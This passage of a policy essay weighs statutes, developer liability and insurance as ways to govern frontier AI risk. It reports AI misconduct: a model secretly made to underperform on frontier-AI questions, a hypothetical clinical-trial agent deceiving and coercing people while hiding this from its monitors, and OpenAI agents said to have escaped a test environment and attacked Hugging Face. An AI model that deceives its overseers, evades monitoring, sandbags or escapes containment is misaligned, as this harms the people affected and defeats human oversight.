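Ball retold the dispute as a story about a country with a drug industry but no drug regulator. A company warns that its new cancer cure is lethal at slightly above the right dose. The government offers a voluntary safety check, which the company skips. After a few patients are hospitalized, the government bans the drug indefinitely. Within weeks the country has gone from almost no control to extreme caution, without passing a law. Ball wrote that he didn't want an FDA for AI. But the real FDA can reject a drug only for reasons listed in a statute, it must explain its decision in writing, and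 the company can appeal, eventually to a court. He called for an act of Congress that would restrain both the industry and the government.

Ball also tried to separate the questions politicians should decide from those they should leave to experts. When Anthropic launched Fable, it secretly weakened the model's answers to questions about building frontier AI, so users thought they were getting its best work. Anthropic soon backed down after complaints. Ball considered whether the secrecy was acceptable a question of fairness, which the public can judge without technical tests. But how dangerous a particular jailbreak is, and how it compares with others, is a technical question. White House officials had tried to answer it in a few days, with little expertise and a grudge against the company.

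Ten days later, in *What Should Be Done*, Ball criticized the officials and their allies who had played down the risks of frontier AI for the past year and treated modest state transparency laws as a bigger threat than catastrophe. He called this "a mistake" and wrote that he had argued against it for nearly two years. His closing "mea culpa" was for not opposing it more forcefully while he worked in the White House.

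Ball compared AI companies with cryptocurrency companies in the early 2020s. After the Biden administration's "raw exercise of state power" against them, even most of crypto's hardcore libertarians decided that clear and predictable regulation was far better than what they were getting. He saw the same change of mind beginning in AI.

Companies that ask for clear rules usually have particular rules in mind. Crypto companies spent more than $100 million on the 2024 elections, and in 2025 they got a federal stablecoin law that many of them had sought. A sceptic about regulators should read an AI bill that the industry welcomes as closely as one it opposes. When Ball wrote his essay, he was about to join OpenAI, whose model the government was holding back, although he stressed that he wasn't speaking for the company.

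Ball had always expected the state to intervene, and that prediction hardly changed during these months. He still wanted private auditors to do most of the technical work, but he now put more weight on a statute. He praised the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from two members of Congress, as a serious starting point.

### Whether a statute would have helped

Critics of regulation see the June directive as an example of how officials use a safety power once they have one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought Anthropic had invited controls but still called the directive a significant escalation in the "politicization of AI". A software trade association told Axios that the directive looked like picking winners and losers. The same administration would appoint the people who enforced a new AI law, so these critics see no reason to expect them to behave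 better.

Safety advocates, by contrast, saw the government's improvisation as a reason to regulate, and some had said so before June. When the White House asked Anthropic in the spring not to widen access to Mythos, Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that "this is what happens in the absence of actual regulation". Researchers had proposed frameworks for years, but legislators hadn't acted in time. After the June directive, Just Security pointed out that Trump had given up a tool in January 2025, when he revoked a Biden order under which the Commerce Department was to collect developers' safety-test results. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

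The two harshest actions, the supply-chain designation and the export directive, each rested on a statute in which Congress gave officials wide discretion over national security. Both sides tend to overlook this. Only the requests about Mythos and GPT-5.6 had no specific legal basis. A new statute would therefore help only if it were narrower than the old ones and stopped officials from using the old ones instead.

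The earlier test for a worthwhile instrument was *r* × *H* > *C*, where *r* is the share of the expected harm *H* that it removes and *C* is its cost. Improvisation adds a term. Let *I* be the net damage that officials do by improvising, after subtracting any harm they prevent, and let *d* be the share of that damage that a statute would avert. The statute is worth having if

*r* × *H* + *d* × *I* > *C*

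Suppose a statute would cost $10 billion a year and improvisation does $15 billion of damage. If the statute averts 80 percent of that damage, it saves $12 billion and is worth having even if it does nothing about AI risk. If it averts only 20 percent, it saves $3 billion and must also prevent at least $7 billion of harm from AI to break even. If it gives officials a new power while leaving the old ones intact, it could add to the damage, making *d* negative.

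A statute might restrain a president. In 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, which had earlier declined to authorise such seizures. If Congress set out how the government may block an AI model, a company could make the same argument against a president who used export controls to avoid that procedure. Section 3(c) of the June order gave Anthropic much less protection, because it limited only that section of the order and the president can rewrite it at any time.

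The argument would be weaker if the government claimed an emergency, and judges often defer to presidents on national security, as the September ruling against Anthropic suggests. Leicht warned that laws written in reaction to a crisis often expand executive power, citing the PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed within weeks of the September 11, 2001, attacks. He wanted Congress to pass a modest bill soon, even if that meant giving up a better one later.

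Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. A law restricting the president's use of export controls against AI models would need either the signature of the president, who has just used them that way, or a two-thirds vote in each house. Leicht thought the administration might accept some limits because many of its officials don't want to be responsible for judging every new AI risk.

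## How to make developers liable for harm

Someone who expects an AI regulator to be captured or overcautious may still support holding developers liable. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, doesn't require an agency to predict which models are dangerous. After somebody is hurt, a court hears evidence about what happened and orders whoever was responsible to pay. Developers who expect this have a reason to look for cheap ways to prevent harm, including ways no official has thought of.

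Liability also fits the public-choice view of government, because an industry can lobby the same agency for years but can't build a relationship with a jury that sits for only one case. Courts are still subject to political pressure. Trial lawyers are an organised group that gains from broad liability, companies lobby legislatures to narrow it, and many state judges and attorneys general have to win elections.

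### Courts compared with regulators

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the choice between liability and regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

One reason to prefer liability for frontier AI is that developers understand their models better than officials do. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, builds his case on this. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he said the key advantage of liability is that the government doesn't have to know which steps would make a system safe. Someone who writes safety rules must estimate the risk and also know how to reduce it, whereas a court can make developers pay for harm and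 let them work out how to prevent it.

Running costs are harder to compare. Courts spend nothing on accidents that never happen, while an agency has to pay its staff either way. But lawsuits are expensive. Ball reports that only about half the money awarded in American tort cases (lawsuits over wrongs other than broken contracts) reaches the victims. The federal programme for vaccine injuries delivers about 85 percent.

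The other two considerations favour regulation. Victims may be unable to tell which model wrote a piece of malicious code, and a developer abroad may ignore an American judgment. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that neither instrument reduces risk properly by itself. Regulators know too little, and liability deters less when injurers may escape a lawsuit or can't pay. Using both generally works better, so his finding doesn't support replacing rules entirely with lawsuits.

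### When the damage exceeds the company's worth

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages it causes. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected cost to society is $100 million a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected cost is only 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million a year.

Now suppose a safety measure would halve the risk for $20 million a year. Society would gain $50 million a year from it, but the company would save only $5 million, so it won't buy the measure even if it knows exactly how dangerous its model is.

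In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell gave the general version. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the chance of an accident, *L* the harm it would do and *W* the company's worth. Society wants the company to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *L*

but if the company cares only about its expected wealth, it will minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *W*

When *W* is much smaller than *L*, the company spends too little on care, and below some level of wealth it spends nothing. It may also start projects that it shouldn't.

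A legal cap on damages has the same effect on a rich company. With a cap of $10 billion, a developer worth $800 billion would have the incentives of one worth $10 billion. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of nuclear plants, and three legal and policy researchers suggested in Lawfare that it might be a model for AI. Weil disagreed in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024). He argued that liability for nuclear plants can serve mainly to compensate victims because regulators know how to make the plants safe. Since nobody knows how to make the most capable AI systems safe, he argued, their developers need to bear the risk of catastrophe themselves.

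Other developers could pay whatever the responsible one can't. Under a proposal described by Oxford Law Blogs (2025), each company's share would depend on how risky it is. A formula would estimate this from figures such as computing power and AI revenue, much as the agency that insures American bank deposits sets its charges. In the example above, rivals would have to pay $90 billion, so they would have a strong reason to watch one another. But computing power and revenue measure size better than carelessness, so a careful large company could owe more than a reckless small one. The arrangement would also give the leading labs a respectable reason to keep newcomers out.

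### Negligence or strict liability

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care. The person suing has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury. According to Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a decision not to build the system doesn't count as such a precaution. Under strict liability, a developer pays no matter how careful it was, though the person suing must still prove that the model caused the harm.

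American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. Someone who uses dynamite must pay for injuries from flying rubble even if they took every sensible precaution. Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat the training and release of unpredictable AI systems the same way.

Shavell's analysis gives a reason to prefer negligence when a company can't pay in full. Suppose the measure that halves the risk costs only $8 million a year. Under strict liability, a company that adopts it still expects to pay $5 million in damages, for a total of $13 million. Its expected cost without the measure is $10 million, so it does nothing. Under negligence, a company that takes proper care owes no damages, so it will spend the $8 million to avoid an expected $10 million. It wouldn't spend $20 million under either rule, although the measure would still be a net benefit to society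 at that price.

But negligence has this advantage only if the court knows what proper care is. Weil argues that strict liability is easier to apply because the court doesn't have to decide that. It also gives developers a reason to invent new precautions, whereas a negligence rule usually demands only established ones. Strict liability therefore suits new dangers that nobody yet knows how to prevent. For a known danger with a known remedy, such as running a hacking agent on a network that isn't sealed off, negligence may work at least as well.

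### Extra damages for smaller accidents

Compensatory damages cover what the victim lost. Punitive damages are paid in addition, and Weil would use them to make developers pay for catastrophes they risked but didn't cause. If an AI system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have done far more, the developer would owe both.

In the running example, the company's expected payments fall short of the expected harm by $90 million a year. Suppose smaller, related accidents have a 1-in-100 chance of happening each year. The extra award *A* then has to satisfy

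0.01 × *A* = $90 million

which gives *A* = $9 billion. The company now expects to pay $100 million a year in all, leaving aside compensation for the smaller accidents. A measure that halves both risks saves it $50 million, so it will spend the $20 million.

This result assumes that the same precaution prevents both small and large accidents, that victims always sue and win, and that the jury knows the probabilities. It also assumes that the company can pay, which it barely can here. If the chance of a smaller accident were 1 in 200, the award would have to be $18 billion, and the company would be judgment-proof again.

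In general, smaller accidents must be at least (*L* − *W*) ÷ *W* times as common as the catastrophe, or nine times in this example. At the $10 million per life that federal agencies use, the loss of eight billion lives in human extinction comes to $80 quadrillion. A developer worth $800 billion could pay the right award only if related accidents were about 100,000 times as common as extinction.

Weil imagined an AI system that is running a clinical trial and can't find enough volunteers. It deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from the humans and the other AI system that are supposed to monitor it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the hundred participants, that would give each of them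 $20 million in punitive damages.

The full formula appears in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ ÷ *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ ÷ *E*ₐ)

*S* is one plaintiff's punitive award, and *N* is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's loss, and *C*ₜ is the total compensable harm that the developer should have expected. *E*ₚ measures how much precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and *E*ₐ is the average for all compensable injuries. A developer would therefore pay much more for an agent that deceived its monitors than for a chatbot that libelled somebody.

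By this formula, $2 billion is the right total for the clinical trial only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If it had a 1-in-10 chance, the participants should share $20 billion. Weil suggests calculating *C*ₜ from the harm a system has actually done, but that would make the award too small if the accident was unlikely.

Current law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. The award in Weil's clinical-trial example is 200 times the compensatory damages. He notes that some precedents support high multiples. A legislature could remove the malice or recklessness requirement by statute, but not a constitutional limit.

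The jury's estimate of 0.2 percent is also the sort of forecast that liability was supposed to avoid. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk needs such an estimate, and that a jury makes it later than a regulator, after seeing the system fail. He adds that juries needn't be precise as long as their errors aren't biased in one direction. That is true only if the company can pay the largest awards. Suppose juries award $1 billion half the time and $17 billion the other half, so the average is the correct $9 billion. A company worth $10 billion will pay $1 billion or $10 billion, an average of $5.5 billion.

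### Hanson's formula and McCluskey's scenarios

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is less worried than many about AI disasters. He wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. His 2023 essay *Foom Liability* concerns "foom", slang for an AI system that improves itself so fast that its owners lose control. Hanson thought many near misses would probably occur for every such disaster. He proposed strict liability, compulsory insurance and damages of

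*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*ᴺ

Here *H* is the harm to the victims, and *M* and *F* are numbers for lawmakers to choose. *N* counts how many of eight conditions helped to cause the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people deliberately
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control
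- it stole other people's property.

If *M* is $10 million and *F* is 3, an accident that does $10 million of harm and meets three of the conditions would cost the developer ($10 million + $10 million) × 3³ = $540 million. If it met all eight, the developer would owe about $131 billion. *M* matters most when a frightening accident does almost no damage, because without it the penalty would be close to zero.

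Hanson wanted a formula so that judges and juries would have less discretion. Weil objects that the formula weights every condition equally and that many of the conditions are matters of degree, so juries would keep much of their discretion. But a jury can more easily decide whether a system deceived people than estimate the chance that it would have killed a million people. Someone who distrusts officials might accept a cruder penalty if it were more predictable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who usually finds such proposals far too weak, said he could see Hanson's helping if governments enforced it worldwide.

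Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, at first thought the idea amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI. He reconsidered in a June 2023 reply, also titled *Foom Liability*. McCluskey would require the most ambitious labs to carry cover for something like $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. He gave rough odds for what would follow if countries agreed on such a rule:

| Outcome | Chance | What happens |
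|---|---|---|
| Leaky ban | 55% | Risky training slows and safety researchers gain one to five years, but clever start-ups escape the rule and may be more reckless |
| Full speed ahead | 20% | Companies press on despite the cost |
| Oligopoly | 10% | Only a handful of companies can afford policies at about $10 billion each |
| Success | 10% | Advanced AI arrives a year or two later, after more safety research |
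| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers are reluctant to sell, and courts keep raising awards |

McCluskey worried less about a lab that knowingly risks extinction than about an overconfident one. An overconfident lab might dismiss the danger of extinction but still respond if its insurer saw a 5 percent chance that its model would start a minor war. He gave the policy only a 5 percent chance of bringing an important safety benefit, but still thought it well worth adopting because the situation looked so dangerous.

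The outcome he considers most likely could bring back the regulator, because somebody has to decide which software is risky enough to need insurance. Start-ups will then design their products around that definition.

### Ball's objections

Ball likes the way courts adjust to harms as they appear, and thinks tort law can handle many accidents with AI products. But he objects to making frontier developers pay when customers misuse their models.

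Ball compares such misuse to the misuse of electricity. People can sue an electricity company if its badly maintained power line starts a fire, but not because a criminal plugged in a computer. He expects AI to become equally basic to the economy. Courts usually ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm, and he thinks almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence. He imagines a world of apes in which someone sells water that gives the drinker a human mind. If the seller were liable for everything the drinkers then did with their minds, nobody would sell the water.

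However, an AI developer can often recognise a dangerous request and refuse it, whereas an electricity company can't tell a forger's printer from a hospital's. Ball himself includes monitoring for illicit requests among the tasks that only developers can take primary responsibility for. He also acknowledges that phone and power companies' protection from liability came with heavy regulation, so they are a poor precedent for protecting AI developers without regulating them. The comparison works better for ordinary uses. A developer shouldn't have to pay for a fraud just because its model corrected the spelling in the fraudster's email.

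Ball also worries that judges and juries with no expertise would write the first AI safety standards, using whatever cases happened to reach them. Most lawsuits end in dismissal or settlement and leave no precedent. In the 1980s, uncertainty about liability caused a panic in the insurance market, and some makers of vaccines and aircraft couldn't afford cover or get it at all. Later reforms made the system more predictable, but Ball thinks a single bad ruling could delay American AI by more than a month, when every month matters in the competition with China.

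Economic theory partly supports him. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) argues that when courts make errors, lawsuits become unpredictable and discourage innovation. It proposes that the government set safety standards in advance and reduce or remove liability for companies that comply. Anyone who uses this argument against lawsuits therefore has to say who should write the standards. Ball would have private auditors write them, and would protect the companies they certify from lawsuits over misuse.

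He also points out that plaintiffs prefer to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an AI agent sold by the Chinese start-up Monica, used models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a careless company had hurt someone with it, Anthropic would have been the easiest target, however small its part. Weil explains that in most American states a victim can collect the full amount from any one of the responsible parties, who can then sue the others for their shares. Some states limit each party to its own share, which is fairer to Anthropic but leaves the victim without the start-up's share if the start-up is bankrupt or out of reach. Making Anthropic pay would also give it a reason to supervise its customers, though it might stop serving small ones instead.

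Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a harder problem. Ball notes that a developer can always apply more safeguards to a model it keeps on its own computers. A plaintiff could therefore always argue that releasing the weights was careless, which would bring negligence close to strict liability. This matters little to Weil, who wants strict liability anyway and would subsidise the public benefits of AI directly instead of excusing the harm. But choosing what to subsidise is another job for the government, and a developer that gives its model away has no sales from which to pay damages.

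Liability for open models would also miss some of the harm. Weil gives the example of Meta releasing a model that helps Chinese labs catch up, which leads OpenAI to release something dangerous in its hurry to stay ahead. No court would hold Meta responsible for that, so Weil thinks some direct regulation of open models may be justified.

### Disasters that come without warning

Courts cannot hold anyone liable after human extinction, so Weil's and Hanson's proposals work by making companies afraid of smaller accidents. They fail if developers expect a catastrophe to come without smaller accidents first. Weil concedes this, and accepts that developers might learn to prevent the embarrassing small accidents without making the large ones less likely. For example, a system that has stopped telling users obvious lies could still be willing to seize power.

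Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, raised another problem. Liability deters a developer that understands the danger but expects others to bear it. It does much less when a developer believes its model is safe, and even a careful developer can make an honest mistake. Weil would address overconfidence by requiring insurance, which brings in a more cautious party, the insurer. He said no policy short of an outright ban would help with honest mistakes.

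A ban would need a competent government, which sceptics don't expect. But liability lets the developer decide whether to take the risk, and people who put the chance of extinction at 10 percent or more have little reason to be content with that.

### The law in December 2026

Congress hasn't passed a liability law for AI, so state tort law governs most claims. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead shield developers from many lawsuits over AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, if the developers published enough about how their models work.

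A 2025 Rhode Island bill came closer to Weil's approach. It would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the model. California passed a narrower law, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026. It prevents companies that built or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

The European Union withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. However, its revised rules on defective products cover software, including AI, that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Victims won't have to prove negligence, but they will still have to show that the product was defective. The rules don't cover businesses' losses.

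The best-known American cases concern chatbots and young people. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her 14-year-old son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let her product-liability claims proceed in May 2025. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product, the outcome Ball complains about. The parents of Adam Raine, 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide.

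Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports ten claims, including two for negligence and two for product liability. Strict liability for defects generally applies to products but not to services, so a ruling that ChatGPT is a product would make later lawsuits much easier. Florida is seeking damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026).

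California's lawsuit of November 16, 2026 is closer to the catastrophes that Weil and Hanson have in mind. In July, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer, according to *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026).

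Most of Ball's objections don't apply to this case, because no customer misused anything. In 2025, before he joined OpenAI, he wrote that the company "could and likely should" face liability if one of its models escaped during testing and began defrauding strangers.

The complaint is also relevant to whether warnings will come before a catastrophe. OpenAI reportedly told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Near misses may therefore be common, as Hanson expected. But nobody has grounds to sue for damages over an incident that injures no outsider, however alarming it is.

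California is seeking civil penalties and a court order to end what it calls a public nuisance, a broad legal term for conduct that endangers the community. It isn't seeking compensation for Hugging Face. An elected official chose the defendant, and a judge may decide how OpenAI must test its models. This should trouble people who prefer courts to regulators because courts have less discretion. Hugging Face could sue under ordinary tort law, but unless it proved malice or recklessness, it would recover only its own losses from the attack, even if the same agents could have done a thousand times as much damage elsewhere.

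## How to use insurance to price AI risk

An insurer has to estimate what an accident will cost before it happens, whereas a lawsuit determines the cost afterward. The insurer loses money if its estimate is too low, so it has good reason to measure a developer's risk, insist on precautions and charge careless developers more. This appeals to people who distrust regulators, because an insurer pays for accidents if it is too lenient and loses customers if it is too cautious, while an official loses no money from either mistake.

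Insurance can also help with judgment-proof developers. In the earlier liability example, a developer worth $10 billion refused to spend $20 million a year to halve a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of doing $100 billion of damage. If the law required it to insure against the full $100 billion, a premium equal to the expected loss would be $100 million a year. The precaution would cut the premium to $50 million, so the developer would willingly spend the $20 million.

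This works only if the insurer can observe the precaution and lowers the premium in response. If every developer paid the same rate, a fully covered one would gain nothing from being careful. This problem, which economists call moral hazard, would even lead it to skip a $4 million precaution that it would have bought to protect its own $10 billion if it were uninsured.

Nobody sells that much cover, either. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) estimates that even the most heavily insured companies carry no more than $20 billion. With $20 billion of cover, the developer's premium and its own expected losses would total $30 million a year. Halving the risk would save it $15 million, so it would again refuse to spend $20 million to do so.

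### Apocalypse insurance

An ordinary insurer could sell cover against human extinction for almost nothing, since nobody would be left to make a claim. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, addressed this problem in *Apocalypse insurance, and the hardline libertarian take on AI risk* (2023), posted on LessWrong under the username So8res. He argued that AI companies should pay in advance to everyone whose life they put at risk, and that more reckless companies should pay more.

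The argument starts from property rights. A factory owner who fills a neighbour's air with lead dust should pay for the damage. Soares called keeping the gains from a gamble and leaving other people with the losses "just theft with extra steps". He concluded that nobody should impose a risk on others without the money or insurance to cover it.

People could still accept risk in exchange for payment. Airlines fly over houses, and occasionally a plane crashes into one. A strict libertarian could bill the airlines a tiny sum for that danger, and they would pay it and keep flying. If an AI company couldn't afford its bill, that would suggest its project wasn't worth the risk.

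Soares's scheme is closer to buying consent than to insurance. Consent would be hard to get because the world's eight billion people would ask very different prices for the same risk of death, and some would refuse any sum. If everyone has to agree, one refusal blocks the project; otherwise, somebody must set a price for people who never accepted it. Some libertarians would object to requiring payment at all. Murray Rothbard thought force was justified only against a threat that was "palpable, immediate, and direct", because people could use vague future dangers to excuse any tyranny.

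Soares would let companies borrow against their future success. A reader objected that a company could then promise humanity an extra 1 percent of a vast future fortune and count that as payment, without making anything safer today. But if companies can't borrow, the bill for its risk could stop a project with a small chance of disaster and an excellent chance of making everyone rich. Soares left such details open and doubted that the world could run the scheme. In practice, he wants governments to enforce a worldwide halt.

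### Working out the premium

Let *P* be the chance that AI destroys the world by 2100, *V* the value of the world and *T* the number of years until then. The annual premium, ignoring interest, is

*P* × *V* ÷ *T*

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good record of predictions) put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. The world produces about $110 trillion a year, so if we value the loss from extinction at 20 years of output, it comes to $2,200 trillion. At 0.38 percent, the expected loss is about $8 trillion. Spread over 75 years, that is roughly $110 billion a year, or about $13 a year for each person alive.

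Twenty years of output is a low value to put on everyone's lives. At the $10 million per life that federal agencies use, the premium would be about 36 times as high.

| Chance of extinction by 2100 | Annual premium if the world is worth 20 years of output | Annual premium at $10 million per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | $110 billion | $4 trillion |
| 3% | $880 billion | $32 trillion |
| 10% | $2.9 trillion | $107 trillion |

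At a 10 percent risk, even the lower premium is more than three times what all American property and casualty insurers collect in a year, and the higher one roughly equals the world's annual output. If the whole 0.38 percent risk falls within the next ten years, the lower premium rises from $110 billion to about $840 billion a year for those ten years.

The formula also requires a more precise estimate of risk than anyone can make. No test can distinguish a start-up with a one in 30 million chance of ending the world from one with a one in 3 million chance, yet on the lower valuation the first would owe about $1 million a year and the second about $10 million.

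Somebody therefore has to choose a row and a column of the table. Soares suggested that prediction markets might supply the probability, but traders can't collect on a bet that everyone will die. Private insurers have no money at stake in extinction either. A legislature, a court or an agency would have to make the choice, and developers would lobby hard when it is between $110 billion and $2.9 trillion. Outsiders could watch one published number more easily than thousands of decisions about individual models. But people who disagree about whether AI is dangerous will disagree about the premium for the same reasons.

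### When insurers make companies more careful

Insurers have a financial stake in disasters that leave someone alive to pay. Trout accepts that nobody can insure against extinction, but expects precautions against smaller catastrophes to reduce the risk of extinction where the two share causes. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up in this market, and says the company didn't fund the research.

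Trout's model compares how careful a company is with and without insurance:

care with insurance = care without it − moral hazard + insurer's efforts

The insurer's efforts include inspections, conditions of cover, risk-based premiums, and safety research. Insurance reduces harm if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard. It can improve on the status quo only if companies take too little care without it. The model doesn't estimate any of these quantities.

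Trout thinks frontier developers take too little care. They are racing for market share, and a developer that pays for safety research shares much of the benefit with competitors. Each would also suffer if a rival caused a disaster that turned the public against AI, but each prefers to let the others pay for prevention. Start-up founders also tend to be overconfident. Trout worries less about large companies being judgment-proof, since companies like Google and Microsoft could pay $20 billion. However, Trout chose that figure because it is about the most that insurers can cover, not because it is the most damage AI could do.

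Insurance has both reduced and increased risk in other industries. American car insurers paid for crash tests long before the federal government did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. One study found that drivers who let an insurer monitor them became 30 percent safer. But Cohen and Dehejia found in 2004 that car insurance also led to more traffic deaths through moral hazard.

Trout cites research in which insurance made companies less careful about small, frequent pollution releases but more careful about disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks. Judson Boomhower found that environmental damage fell sharply when Texas made oil and gas producers post financial guarantees. About 6 percent of producers left the market, mostly small ones with poor records. The pollution studies are the most encouraging evidence for AI insurance, though insurers know far more about how storage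 tanks fail than about how frontier models might.

A liability insurer can also save money without preventing any harm. After cyberattacks, some insurers have supplied lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim company, because a written report might prove negligence. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff cite this record to question AI insurance. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) replies that cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and require protections such as multi-factor authentication. But Trout agrees that only a change in the law would stop insurers from hiding evidence. Insurance therefore needs legislators' help to work well, and Trout recommends strict liability and compulsory disclosure.

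Insurance also covers less than many people want AI policy to cover. Companies can't insure against harm they intend, and a liability insurer has no reason to prevent harm its customer won't have to pay for. If the law doesn't hold developers responsible when criminals misuse their models, insurers will ignore the kind of catastrophe that worries Ball most.

### Shared failures and cheap policies

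Insurers can usually predict their total losses because accidents happen independently. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1 percent annual chance of a $10 million claim. It expects ten claims a year, totaling $100 million, and $200 million will cover its losses in more than 99 percent of years.

Now suppose all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and a single flaw would harm every one of them. The expected loss is still $100 million, but it now comes from a 1 percent chance of losing $10 billion. The insurer must hold 50 times as much money or risk bankruptcy. Much of the AI economy runs on a few models, so AI losses could easily be correlated like this.

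Competition can make the problem worse. In a new market, insurers may charge too little to win customers and collect data on claims. They soon discover the mistake if claims are frequent, but a policy against a rare catastrophe can look profitable for decades, and the underwriter who sold it may have retired by the time the catastrophe happens. Insurers also hesitate to spend money on prevention if a rival can then offer the safer customer a lower price.

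Before the attacks of September 2001, American insurers commonly covered terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers price uncertain risks fairly well once they have noticed them, but do badly with dangers they haven't imagined.

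Governments try to prevent reckless underpricing by making insurers hold reserves. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. An insurer could meet that standard and still be unable to pay for a 1-in-1,000-year AI catastrophe. Private insurance also depends on a public regulator, although an older and better understood one than an AI agency would be.

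### Ways to arrange the cover

If insurance is voluntary, the developers that most need it are the least likely to buy it. Overconfident companies underestimate their risk, and companies with too little money to pay large damages have little reason to insure against them. Trout therefore favours compulsory cover, but only for a few frontier developers and only for named catastrophes. Each developer would need at least $2 billion of cover from an insurer with a high credit rating. Trout thinks a broader rule that required $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm would mostly generate paperwork, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and wait to see which small claims came in.

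Insurers told Trout that they might sell a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover for 6 to 10 percent of the limit each year. Trout expects most to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. A 10 percent rate would be fair for a disaster that happened once a decade, so that rate probably includes a large charge for uncertainty. At 10 percent, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, which a leading developer could afford but a small one couldn't.

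Large technology companies often insure themselves through captives, which are insurers they own. Trout would not let captives satisfy the requirement because they add no independent judgement. Trout would prefer developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Members of a mutual pay for one another's accidents, so they have a reason to share safety research and object when one of them cuts corners. If developers refused, the government could make insurers set up a joint pool.

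A mutual insurer made up of leading labs should worry anyone who fears regulatory capture. Its members would decide what a newcomer must do to get coverage, and a newcomer couldn't legally operate without it. American law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules, though not from the ban on boycotts. Trout notes that no single member would control the board, but several large members could share an interest in keeping out a small competitor.

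The insurer would in effect hold a licensing power. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives the example of oil tankers, which need liability insurance to dock at nearly all major terminals. When sanctions cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian oil, they couldn't unload, and Iran's exports collapsed. A government that wanted to stop a particular AI developer could likewise try putting pressure on its insurer.

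Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors instead. A developer pays investors interest well above the safe rate while a trustee holds their money. If a defined disaster happens, the money goes towards the damage, and otherwise the investors get it back. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used such bonds to cover earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) argues that AI bonds could cover risks too extreme for ordinary insurance and push labs towards stricter safety standards. Trading would also produce a public estimate of each developer's risk. But investors would have to agree in advance on what counts as an AI disaster, and the price would leave out the risk of extinction, because no investment would pay out afterwards.

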